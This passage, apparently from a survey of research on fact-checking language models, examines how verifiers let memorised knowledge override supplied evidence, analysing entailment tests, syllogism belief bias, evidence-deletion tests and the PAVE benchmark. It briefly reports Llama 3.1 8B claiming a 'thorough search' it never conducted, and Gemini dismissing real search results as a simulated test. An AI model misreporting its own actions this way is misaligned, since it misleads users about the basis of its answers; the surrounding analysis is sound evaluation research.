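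Part of the fall in recall comes from predicting "entails" less often overall. As GPT-3.5's recall dropped from 92.3% to 55.3%, its precision rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, so its "entails" predictions were correct slightly more often. The effect was again weaker on RTE-1, where PaLM lost about two points of recall with either kind of real name.

McKenna and colleagues also tried to reduce GPT-3.5's reliance on memory by changing the prompt. They described the statements as hypothetical and added "Ignore the veracity of these statements." With random premises, the rate of wrong "entails" answers fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the others. The first rate was still 2.2 times the second, so GPT-3.5 answered "entails" slightly less often but showed no sign of relying less on memory.

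This result comes from one wording of the instruction, tested on one old model. The researchers did not try it on LLaMA and PaLM because those models had not been trained to follow instructions. In the question-answering tests, some newer models mostly obeyed similar instructions.

### Mislabelled pairs and self-reported memory

A random premise can entail the hypothesis by chance. McKenna and colleagues inspected their altered pairs and found that 86.6% were clearly not entailments, 3.8% were undecided and 9.6% were entailments. For that 9.6%, the test counted the correct answer, "entails", as an error.

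If the accidental entailments were spread evenly and GPT-3.5 accepted all of them, removing them would strengthen the result: the error rates would fall to about 35% and 10%, and the ratio would rise from 2.2 to about 3.4. The labels weaken the finding only if these entailments are concentrated among attested hypotheses. They might be, because a general statement such as "ephedrine is used in medicine" is both easy to entail and likely to be well known.

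GPT-3.5's answer rates imply that it judged about three-quarters of the hypotheses true. In the worst case, where all of the accidental entailments were in that group, its error rate there would fall from 41.3% to about 33%, and the ratio to about 1.7. Adding the undecided pairs would lower the ratio to about 1.5. So for GPT-3.5, mislabelling could explain a good part of the effect at most, and probably explains much less.

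The way the researchers measured attestation is a bigger worry. They asked the model under test whether a statement was true, but familiar phrasing might lead the model to answer both "true" and "entailment" without any memory of the fact. The model can also guess "true" about something it never read.

To check for this, McKenna and colleagues split the Levy/Holt pairs again by a majority vote of the three models. The gap between agreeing and disagreeing pairs barely changed for LLaMA (from 57.4 to 58.8 points), grew for PaLM (from 47.6 to 52.4) and shrank for GPT-3.5 (from 74.2 to 47.3). They report no significant effect, which seems generous for GPT-3.5, whose gap fell by more than a third. Quirks specific to GPT-3.5 may have inflated its first figure, or the vote may be a poorer guide to what that model in particular remembers. The vote also isn't fully independent of the model under test,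 which supplies one of the three votes.

A gap of 47 points is still large, so the bias appears in this check as well, but the fall from 85.0 to 10.8 is not a good measure of its size. The ratios from the random-premise test were not checked this way. Attested hypotheses may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to memory, such as being more general. Changing the names gives better evidence on that point because it keeps the predicates the same.

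### Hiding the names or making use of them

Replacing names with their types, called entity masking, also works as a remedy. With masking, scores on the Levy/Holt pairs where memory had disagreed with the label rose from 8.1 to 34.4 for LLaMA, from 10.8 to 18.8 for GPT-3.5 and from 31.5 to 46.6 for PaLM. Scores on the other pairs fell by 13 to 21 points because the models could no longer use memories that agreed with the label. The overall benefit therefore depends on how often memory disagrees with the label.

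Masking also made the models rely more on another shortcut, word frequency. They tended to accept an entailment when the premise's predicate was rarer than the hypothesis's. This often works because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as with "whisper" and "talk". But the models did this even when the premises were random. With masked names, wrong "entails" answers were 1.6 to 2.0 times more likely when the premise had the rarer predicate.

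Masking is also difficult in fact-checking because the claim and the passage may refer to the same thing differently. If the claim names Amazon Web Services and the passage says "Amazon's cloud unit", a program has to match the two before it can give them the same placeholder, which takes the kind of knowledge masking is meant to exclude. When a name or date is in dispute, masking might also hide what the verifier has to compare.

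*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead makes use of the bias. Its pipeline has the model rewrite the premise into several versions that it treats as true, judge the matching hypothesis for each, and combine the answers.

Suppose the question is whether owning something entails having bought it. The rewritten premises might include "Google owns YouTube" and "Google owns Gmail". Google built Gmail, so a model that relies on memory will reject "Google bought Gmail", which moves the combined answer towards "no", the correct answer. A single remembered fact is not evidence about entailment, but if the hypothesis is consistently true across many cases where the premise is true, that is some evidence for entailment.

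With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, scored near zero when the correct labels contradicted what the models remembered. The pipeline improved their overall performance and reduced the effect of attestation bias, but it made the frequency bias worse.

It can also mistake correlations for entailments. Almost any capital city a model names will have an airport, but a passage that calls a city a capital doesn't entail that it has one. Many claims also have no parallel cases to draw on. The claim about two named men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque depended on whether the passage identified them, which similar facts couldn't settle.

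### Newer models and human belief bias

The random-premise test has been rerun at least once on newer models. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used it on two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The bias persisted, but it shrank when the models reasoned step by step, and shrank further after the researchers trained them on counterfactual pairs, which are logically valid but don't match real facts.

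Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split Levy/Holt by whether word frequency pointed to the right answer. Nearly all of the smaller Llama 3 model's gain from the counterfactual training came on pairs where it did, with scores rising from 74.0 to 85.2. On the other pairs, scores rose only from 61.7 to 62.5.

For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from syllogisms, which psychologists have long used to study a similar weakness in people. For example, "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. People often accept such arguments and reject valid ones with implausible conclusions, a tendency called belief bias. McKenna and colleagues note that in 2022 Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar effect in language models and likened it to the human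 one.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect with 1,280 syllogisms, balanced so that every logical type appeared with both plausible and implausible conclusions. When answering directly, Qwen2.5 32B correctly labelled every valid argument in the test set that had a plausible conclusion, but only 60.9% of those with an implausible one. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.0% when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5% when it was plausible. The average of the two gaps fell from about 35 points to about 10 when the model reasoned step by step. For the newer Qwen3 14B, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap from 21 points to 1.

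They also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged the internal activity before "valid" answers and before "invalid" ones and took the difference, then did the same for "true" and "false". The two differences pointed in similar directions, and adding the truth difference to a model's internal activity could flip its verdict on validity. Step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly change their similarity, so it seems to help models reach the right answer without separating validity from truth internally.

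The best models of 2025 had almost no belief bias on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. The difference was 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B.

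The two small differences are convincing because both models got nearly everything right. The 31.6-point difference is not a convincing measure of belief. Half of the 160 syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items are invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would show a difference of about 52 points, regardless of whether the conclusions were believable. Llama 3.3 70B accepted fewer than half of the valid arguments, and its general tendency to reject arguments would alone produce a difference of roughly 23 points.

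*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B, a small model, still shows a high content effect, the broader term for this bias. The paper was an entry in a competition that scored systems on 960 syllogisms, both for accuracy and for how little believability affected their answers (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026).

A model can probably set memory aside more easily when judging a syllogism than when judging a claim. "All", "some" and "no" follow fixed rules, and a model can work through an argument about blargs and zimons as well as one about roses. But to decide whether living in Texas makes someone a Texas politician, a model has to use what it learned about the words while ignoring what it learned about George Bush.

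## Verdicts that survive when the evidence is removed

The entailment tests changed the premise to see whether the verdict changed with it. A simpler test for memory is to remove the evidence. In the support task, a verifier that receives no passages should always answer "not enough information". In the truth task, its accuracy shows how well it can judge claims without evidence.

### Judging claims with nothing to read

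In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues asked three small open models whether single-fact claims were true, both without documents and with the top five snippets from a Google search. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance, as a percentage, that a model rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 50, and a perfect model would score 100.

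Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.7 across nine sets of claims without search snippets and 77.7 with them. GPT-4.1, a far larger OpenAI model, scored 84.0 without snippets, higher than any of the three small models scored with them.

Llama's whole gain came from two of the nine sets. On AVeriTeC its score rose from 62.9 to 74.4, and on X-Fact, which has claims in 25 languages, from 51.9 to 73.3. Part of the X-Fact gain may have little to do with knowledge, because models asked to judge without documents refused up to 58% of non-English claims. On the other seven sets, the snippets left Llama's score unchanged or lowered it by up to 2.8 points. The snippets helped Ministral 8B more. Its score on claims made from PopQA questions rose from 64 to 76, while Llama's was 72.8 with or without snippets.

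These models had to choose between true and false, but *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) also allowed "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". Llama 3.1 8B judged 500 AVeriTeC claims by writing three questions about each one, answering them from its own knowledge and then giving a verdict. It refuted 133 claims, supported 99, found conflicting evidence for 33 and answered "not enough evidence" for 235. It therefore gave one of the other three verdicts on just over half of the claims, although it had no evidence for any of them.

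One claim was that the actor Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Llama had no way to search, but it wrote that it had found no credible sources "after conducting a thorough search". It suggested that the story might be a rumour and answered "not enough evidence", which was the right label for the support task.

Bakke and Heggelund compare the unaided verdicts with those of HerO, an open fact-checking pipeline, which they ran with the same model and retrieved documents. They do not report how accurate the unaided verdicts were. HerO agreed with 81% of the unaided "refuted" verdicts, but it refuted two-thirds of all the claims, so some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Their figures imply that it agreed with only 38 of the 99 "supported" verdicts. Other models may abstain less. Bakke and Heggelund cite a 2023 experiment by Hoes and colleagues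 in which ChatGPT declined to give a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims.

HerO also draws on Llama's memory before the verdict, when Llama writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and the system searches for documents that resemble it. When Bakke and Heggelund told Llama to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides, about half of the retrieved documents changed, but the share of claims given each label changed by at most 4 percentage points. The different documents may have contained much the same information, or Llama may have made little use of them. Verdicts could also have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals.

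### Correct labels from the wording alone

A model can also give the right verdict without evidence when it has no memory of the fact. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to label FEVER claims without showing it the evidence. It labelled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

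Much of this came from how people had written the claims. FEVER's annotators often made a false claim by negating a true one, so phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" signaled that a claim was false. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues also trained two versions of a simpler classifier. Accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learned from a large text collection and 54.1% with random ones, so general knowledge seems to have added little.

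They then built a test in which the claim alone doesn't reveal the verdict. For example, to go with the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, they wrote a second claim calling him American, altered the passage about him to match, and paired each claim with each passage. Every claim is supported by one passage and refuted by the other, so a classifier that sees only claims can do no better than 50%. BERT, this time trained on evidence as well as claims, scored 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new pairs.

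Wording cues are probably the main reason for the drop, but the altered passages also contradict the facts, so a model that remembered Roth's nationality would make some of the same mistakes. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained BERT further on about 700 symmetric pairs. Its accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%.

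Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a verifier used its evidence. Suppose a verifier labels 100 claims as true or false and gets 75 right without retrieved passages and 80 right with them. The passages may have changed as few as 5 verdicts or as many as 45, if they corrected 25 wrong verdicts and made 20 correct ones wrong. Even when a verdict stayed the same, the verifier may have used the passage for a fact it would otherwise have recalled from memory.

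### Deleting the sentences a verifier cites

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), Deng, Cao and colleagues test whether a verifier depends on evidence by deleting whatever the verifier cites as the basis for its verdict. They call this test Fact-Ablated Evaluation.

The verifier receives a document as a list of numbered sentences and returns a label together with the numbers of the sentences that justify it. Suppose it labels the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London "supported" and cites sentence 1. A program then deletes sentence 1 and runs the verifier again. If no remaining sentence settles the claim, the label should now be "not enough information". In the paper's example, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters still returned "supported" and cited sentence 7 instead. The program would then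 delete sentence 7 and run the verifier again, continuing for four rounds of deletion.

Deng and colleagues stopped at four because accuracy had levelled off by then. They left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information" from the start, so the correct label with the full document is always "supported" or "refuted". They keep scoring against that label after the deletions, which means that high accuracy in the later rounds is a bad sign. If $a_0$ is the accuracy with the full document and $a_r$ the accuracy after $r$ deletions, their three measures are:

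$$IS=1-\frac{a_1}{a_0}\qquad ER=1-\frac{a_4}{a_0}\qquad IO=1-\frac{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}{4}$$

Immediate Sensitivity (IS) is the share of the original accuracy lost after one deletion. End-State Retention (ER) is the share lost after four deletions, so despite its name, a high value means that little accuracy remains. Ideal Offset (IO) uses the average accuracy over all four rounds and doesn't divide by the starting accuracy. Deng and colleagues report all three as percentages, and higher is meant to be better.

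On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B had an Immediate Sensitivity of 43.8%, an End-State Retention of 67.9% and an Ideal Offset of 62.8%. In terms of accuracy, 83.1% of Llama's verdicts were correct before any deletions. It still gave the original label for 46.7% of claims after one deletion and 26.7% after four.

The table gives the same conversion for all four off-the-shelf models in the main comparison. Each cell shows accuracy with the full document, after one deletion, and after four deletions. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, Climate-FEVER pairs climate claims with sentences from Wikipedia, and Check-COVID pairs COVID-19 claims with scientific and medical sources.

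| Verifier | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 / 46.7 / 26.7 | 82.7 / 43.2 / 5.6 | 69.4 / 43.6 / 18.8 | 83.1 / 45.9 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 / 39.3 / 19.0 | 83.4 / 31.0 / 0.8 | 65.5 / 16.3 / 2.2 | 88.6 / 29.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 / 27.5 / 3.8 | 76.3 / 20.2 / 0.1 | 51.7 / 10.5 / 0.0 | 83.7 / 26.0 / 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 / 20.1 / 1.3 | 77.4 / 18.4 / 1.7 | 48.6 / 12.8 / 1.5 | 79.9 / 23.3 / 2.9 |

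Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best on FEVER by all three measures, with an Immediate Sensitivity of 75.2%, an End-State Retention of 98.3% and an Ideal Offset of 90.7%. It also had the lowest accuracy there before any deletions. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the four models with the full document, still gave the original label for nearly a fifth of FEVER claims after four deletions.

Verifiers seldom switched between "supported" and "refuted". The highest rate of such switches was 2.98%, for Llama on SciFact, so most of the lost verdicts turned into "not enough information". Switches between the two were too rare to make lost accuracy a misleading measure.

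All four are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and the results say little about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Neurons and hidden states

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory inside the verifier by comparing its neuron activity under the evidence-only and claim-only prompts. For each prompt, they selected the most active neurons that together accounted for 90% of the activity. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%.

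They take the overlap as a sign of shared fact-checking behaviour, and the neurons found only with the claim-only prompt as a sign of stored knowledge that may compete with the evidence. But both prompts contain the same claim and ask for the same kind of verdict, so a large overlap is likely even in a verifier that never uses memory when it has a document. The neurons specific to one prompt may reflect the missing document or the different instruction. It is hard to say whether 73.3% is high without knowing how much either set overlaps with the neurons active in an unrelated task.

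Another measurement concerned the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed just before it begins its answer. Let $h_0$ be the hidden state with the full document, $h_r$ the state after $r$ deletions and $h_K$ the state with no document at all. Deng and colleagues measured whether deletions move the state in the direction of $h_K$:

$$D_r=\cos\left(h_r-h_0,\;h_K-h_0\right)$$

A value of 1 means the deletions move the hidden state directly towards the no-evidence state, and a value of 0 means they move it at right angles to that direction. For the ordinary Llama model, the value rose as the deletions continued on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. On SciFact, it rose from 0.427 to 0.456.

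The level means little because both differences start from $h_0$, so even three unrelated states (equally long and at right angles to one another) would give a value of 0.5. The rise has an obvious explanation that doesn't involve memory, because each deletion makes the prompt more like the one with no document.

Deng and colleagues also tested a verifier trained with REAL, their method for teaching models to abstain when the evidence is gone, and its line was much flatter. But that verifier usually abstains after the first deletion, and it is trained to cite nothing when it abstains. The program then has nothing more to delete, so the prompt stays the same in later rounds, and the hidden state should too, whether or not memory plays any part.

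Measurements like these can show that a model's internal activity with little evidence resembles its activity with none, but not that memory produced the verdict. To show that, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the verdict changed, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did when they flipped judgments about syllogisms.

### Do verifiers rely more on memory than on evidence?

Models lost most of their correct verdicts when Deng and colleagues deleted evidence, which makes it hard to accept their conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini lost 55% of its original accuracy after a single deletion, Qwen lost 67% and Gemini lost 75%. Only Llama kept more than half, and it had lost 68% by the fourth deletion. On the other three datasets, the models kept almost none of their original accuracy after four deletions,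 except for Llama on Climate-FEVER.

Surviving verdicts are a problem if they come from memory, but some may have been justified by evidence that remained in the document. The program deletes only what the verifier cites, and verifiers sometimes fail to cite the gold evidence. With the full FEVER document, Llama gave the right label for 83.1% of claims, but it both gave the right label and cited at least one gold sentence for only 76.3%. For the 6.8% where it gave the right label without citing a gold sentence, the first deletion left all the gold evidence in place. The same gap for GPT-4o-mini is 5.3 points. When a claim has several gold sentences and the verifier cites only one, the others also remain.

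A document may also contain valid evidence that nobody marked as gold. *FEVER* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators considered more than one sentence suitable for 31.75% of claims, and that their selection of evidence had a recall of 72.36%, so they missed more than a quarter of the suitable sentences. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a partial repair, in which the organisers had new evidence retrieved by competing systems annotated and added it to the test set. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it difficult to distinguish reading from remembering.

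To find out how often this matters, a person has to look at each case. In the Queen example, a later sentence might mention the band's British fans and first London concerts, and readers could disagree about whether that is enough. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, had people judge such cases for three older models, BERT and two of its successors. They removed sentences or phrases from gold evidence and asked annotators to judge, without using outside knowledge, whether the rest was still sufficient.

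In one group of 200 cases, a sentence was removed from the evidence for a FEVER claim, and all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient. The annotators agreed with the models in 81 of these cases, 61 because the deleted sentence was irrelevant to the claim and 20 because the remaining text repeated the information. When only a phrase was removed, they agreed in 149 of 200 cases. For example, the evidence can omit the length of Efraim Diveroli's prison term and still support the claim that he went to federal prison.

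In the other 119 sentence deletions, the models were wrong to keep their verdicts. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on either stored knowledge or patterns in the claims. The ratio of 81 to 119 doesn't apply to Deng and colleagues' test, which deletes every sentence the verifier cited, but it does show that researchers can't assume a surviving verdict is a mistake.

The levelling-off after several rounds is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. Deng and colleagues note that verifiers in the late rounds often cite sentence numbers that don't exist. The program then can't delete anything, so the next round presents the same document again. Repeated verdicts on an unchanged document should count as one observation. Still, a verifier that answers "supported" and cites a nonexistent sentence has failed the support task, whatever the cause.

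The difference between datasets is consistent with the model relying on memory. After four deletions, GPT-4o-mini kept 19.0% of its verdicts on FEVER and between 0.8% and 2.3% elsewhere. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which language models recall well, and many concern famous people and works. But a Wikipedia page may also state a fact more than once, while a research abstract is short enough that four deletions leave little to cite. Wording could also add to the difference, since FEVER's negated claims are easy to recognise as false.

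The most direct way to separate these explanations is to ask the model for its verdict with no document. If verdicts survive often among claims the model also judges correctly without a document, and rarely among the rest, memory or wording is probably responsible. If they survive equally often in both groups, leftover evidence is more likely. Deng and colleagues already had the no-document prompt, which they used for the neuron and hidden-state measurements. People could also reread the remaining text for a sample of surviving verdicts, as in the work by Atanasova and colleagues, to estimate how many were justified.

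Verdicts that disappear when the evidence is removed also need checking, because verifiers sometimes abstain even when they have all the evidence they need. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the errors on 34 supported or refuted claims that their system had labelled "not enough information". The prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier abstained on 15 of those, and a rule in the surrounding program overturned its verdict on the other 18.

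A verifier that abstains easily will score well on Deng and colleagues' test. One that answered "not enough information" to every claim would have an Ideal Offset of 100%, the best possible score. This may be part of why Gemini and Qwen did well. On Climate-FEVER, they labeled only about half of the claims correctly even with the full document, and Qwen had the best Ideal Offset of the four models, 96.1%. Deleting an equal number of uncited sentences instead would show how many verdicts change because the document is shorter or the model answers inconsistently. Only the additional changes that occur when the cited sentences are deleted are good evidence that those sentences mattered.

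## The PAVE test of correcting wrong beliefs and keeping right ones

Deleting evidence shows whether a verdict depends on it, but not whether the evidence improves the verdict. A verifier that changes its verdict after reading a passage may have corrected a mistake or made one. PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), a test from June 2026, distinguishes these outcomes by recording the verifier's verdict before it sees any evidence. PAVE uses the truth task, so the verifier may use its own knowledge as well as the passage.

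To do well on PAVE, a verifier has to correct a wrong prior verdict when given accurate evidence and keep a right one when given false evidence. The prompt doesn't label the evidence as accurate or false.

### Four states of belief

To find the prior verdict, the researchers give the verifier the claim alone and ask it to answer "support" or "refute". They repeat the request several times with random sampling. They call a claim "known" if the answers agree and "unknown" if they vary. A model can be consistently wrong, so "confident" and "unsure" are better names. Dividing each group by whether the verdict is right gives four states: confidently right, confidently wrong, unsure but right, and unsure and wrong.

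The number of repeats affects how claims are sorted. If a model answers "support" 90% of the time, five runs will all agree about 59% of the time, but twenty runs will all agree only about 12% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsure claims levelled off after about 20 runs.

A model can answer consistently without holding a belief about the claim. If it always refutes unfamiliar claims, PAVE will count it as confidently wrong about the true ones. The prompt doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

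### Gold evidence and forged evidence

Most of the claims come from Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, and from QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims that fact-checkers have judged. PAVE treats the web text that accompanies these claims as gold evidence, but that text may not always be enough to determine whether a claim is true.

Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) gathered the PolitiFact evidence for *DeClarE* by searching for each claim, taking the top 30 results, discarding pages from the fact-checking sites and extracting the 100 words of each remaining page that best matched the claim. The resulting snippets are relevant to the claim but may not be enough for a verdict. They also reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to two and counted "half true" as true. A verifier that refutes a half-true claim is therefore marked wrong, and an accurate passage explaining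 which half is false gives it little reason to change its verdict.

Better evidence improves verdicts only to a limited extent. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to judge numerical claims from either search snippets or the paragraphs in which fact-checkers had justified their verdicts. Its F1 score, averaged over the labels, was 57.1 with the snippets and 62.9 with the justifications. Some of the uncorrected errors in PAVE are therefore probably due to hard claims and weak evidence rather than to models relying on what they remember.

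The researchers used GPT-4o to make the false evidence in two ways. For the entity swaps, it replaced the names, dates and places in a genuine passage that related to the claim with others of the same type. A passage about American air strikes in Yemen in March 2025 became one about strikes in Oman in March 2026, and Operation Rough Rider became Operation Iron Stallion. GPT-4o also wrote new passages to refute true claims or support false ones. One claim, labelled true, was that loopholes in the federal tax code reward companies for shipping jobs overseas. The invented passage described generous tax credits for companies that create jobs at home.

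The Yemen example has the same weakness as the passage about a war on Taiwan. Strikes in Oman in 2026 don't rule out strikes in Yemen in 2025, so a verifier that still supports the claim may have treated the passage as irrelevant. Three annotators checked 100 of the forgeries and found that 88% gave a clearly misleading signal about the claim. In the other cases, keeping the right verdict may not show that the verifier resisted misleading evidence.

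Most models kept their original answers less often when shown invented passages than when shown entity swaps. For Mistral 7B, the rate was 56% lower. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to follow fluent passages than ones with swapped names.

### Correction, persistence and margin

The correction rate is the share of wrong prior verdicts that become right when the verifier reads gold evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right prior verdicts that stay right when it reads false evidence:

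$$CR=\frac{\text{wrong verdicts corrected}}{\text{all wrong prior verdicts}}\qquad PR=\frac{\text{right verdicts kept}}{\text{all right prior verdicts}}$$

Neither rate means much alone. A verifier that ignores all evidence has perfect persistence, and one that believes every passage has perfect correction, at least where the passages settle the claims. PAVE therefore combines the two rates into a margin:

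$$M=PR+CR-1$$

The verifier that ignores all evidence scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does the one that believes all of it. One that changes its verdict at random 40% of the time has a persistence rate of 0.6 and a correction rate of 0.4, so it also scores 0. A positive margin means the verifier is more likely to keep a right verdict when shown false evidence than to keep a wrong verdict when shown accurate evidence.

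Although the researchers define the margin with one pair of rates, their main table adds two margins, one for confident verdicts and one for unsure ones. For DeepSeek V3, the best of the seven models in that table, the sum is:

$$(0.717+0.4075-1)+(0.4405+0.6699-1)=0.235$$

A perfect verifier scores 2 on this scale, so DeepSeek's result averages about 0.12 per state. The sum weights the two states equally, regardless of how many claims each contains. DeepSeek's published rates imply that it was unsure about only about 7% of the claims, yet those claims account for nearly half of its margin.

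### Results for seven verifiers

Verifiers that were confidently wrong corrected themselves in only 24.7% to 43.7% of cases when given gold evidence. This weakness matters when a model checks its own claims, because it may well believe the ones it got wrong. Verifiers that were confidently right kept their correct judgment in 30.0% to 71.7% of cases when given false evidence.

The table gives percentages for each model. The "held firm" column combines confident and unsure verdicts and is derived from each model's accuracy before and after it saw the false evidence. The last column covers a separate set of true claims about recent events, all of which the model had refuted before it saw evidence.

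| Verifier | Right without evidence | Held firm against false evidence | Corrected when confidently wrong | Corrected when unsure and wrong | Accepted recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 55.0 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 26.4 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 58.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.7 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 88.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.7 | 61.6 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
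| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5 | 39.8 | 24.7 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 40.2 | 97.3 |

All seven corrected themselves more often when they had been unsure, though for Mistral 7B the difference was under one point.

Qwen3 32B lost the most. Without evidence it was right on 87.7% of the claims, more than 23 points ahead of DeepSeek. After false evidence it was still right on only 44.7%, compared with 45.1% for DeepSeek. The researchers describe this as a reversal. The order did reverse, but the word overstates a gap of 0.4 points, especially as Qwen's persistence rate on confident verdicts had a standard deviation of 23 points. Still, Qwen's lead disappeared and its margin was −0.115, which anyone choosing a verifier by its accuracy without evidence would have missed.

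The researchers also compared four sizes of Llama 3. The models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters had negative margins, while the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.50, only a quarter of the maximum. The small models kept wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so their persistence didn't indicate good judgment. Persistence fell between the 3B and 8B models, then recovered at 70B, where the correction rate also rose markedly. The result suggests that size helps a verifier correct wrong verdicts while keeping right ones, though it comes from only one model family.

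Mistral 7B's results are hard to interpret. It was wrong on 85.3% of the claims, where random guessing would get half right, and nearly all of those wrong verdicts counted as unsure under PAVE. Yet when the researchers asked it to judge claims using ten different wordings of the labels, such as "true" or "correct", its answers agreed 98.3% of the time. The reported chance agreement for that test was 0.852, which is the level expected if a model gives one of two labels to about 92% of claims. Mistral seems to favour one answer heavily, whatever it has learned about the claim.

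A model's rates can also vary widely with the claims. On PubHealth, a set of health claims with more than two labels, Llama 3 8B corrected 73.6% of its confident errors, compared with 30.8% in the main test. The researchers write that its margin on PubHealth was positive, but their table gives −0.007, which matches the rates.

### Events after the training cutoff

To test outdated beliefs, the researchers collected 3,995 events from Wikipedia's current-events pages for 2024 and 2025. They treated an event as new to a model if it happened after the model's release. They left out claims about new events that the model judged correctly without evidence, because a right answer could have been a lucky guess. So in this part of the test, the model's verdict without evidence is always "refute" and the right answer is always "support".

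Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected about 74% of these true events after reading the evidence, and Phi-4 about 75%. Llama 3 8B rejected under 3%.

Similar failures turn up in ordinary use. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a test by the magazine Wired, which asked chatbots about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. This resembles the prior verdicts in PAVE, because the model flatly denied an event that its training data could not have included. Models can also fail when they have the evidence. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, by the blogger jefftk, reproduces Gemini's reasoning about a question on the vice president hosting The Charlie Kirk Show from the White House. Gemini read its search results correctly but overruled them, deciding that the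 events were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled imaginary scenarios.

A rejection is harder to interpret in PAVE because the evidence doesn't always report the event. One claim is that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 to win the 2025 Club World Cup and that Cole Palmer won the Golden Ball. The passage printed with it gives the date, the stadium and the two teams, but neither the result nor the award. A verifier that still doubts the score after reading this passage has not ignored the evidence. PAVE counts a verifier that accepts the claim as having learned from the evidence, although accepting it would be wrong in the support task.

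A model may also know a lot about an event that happened after its training ended. GPT-4o-mini, whose knowledge stops in October 2023, supported the claim that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park on May 18, 2025. It knew about the planned move to a new stadium and when seasons usually end. The PAVE researchers call this a hallucination because the model couldn't have known the date. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that such partial knowledge is common. They had six models write fact-checking articles from memory about 901 claims from the last three months of 2025, then compared the facts in those articles with those human fact-checkers had used. For 17% to 29% of the claims, the overlap was large enough to suggest that the model already had the evidence it needed. These shares are approximate because the two automatic measures of similarity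 in meaning agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of a sample. PAVE removes the claims a model gets right from memory, but a model can still know the background to a claim it rejects.

A verifier should give up an old belief more easily when the fact can change, such as who runs a company, than when it is stable, such as who founded it. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar built a benchmark from recent changes to test whether a fact's changeability affects how models resolve conflicts between memory and text.

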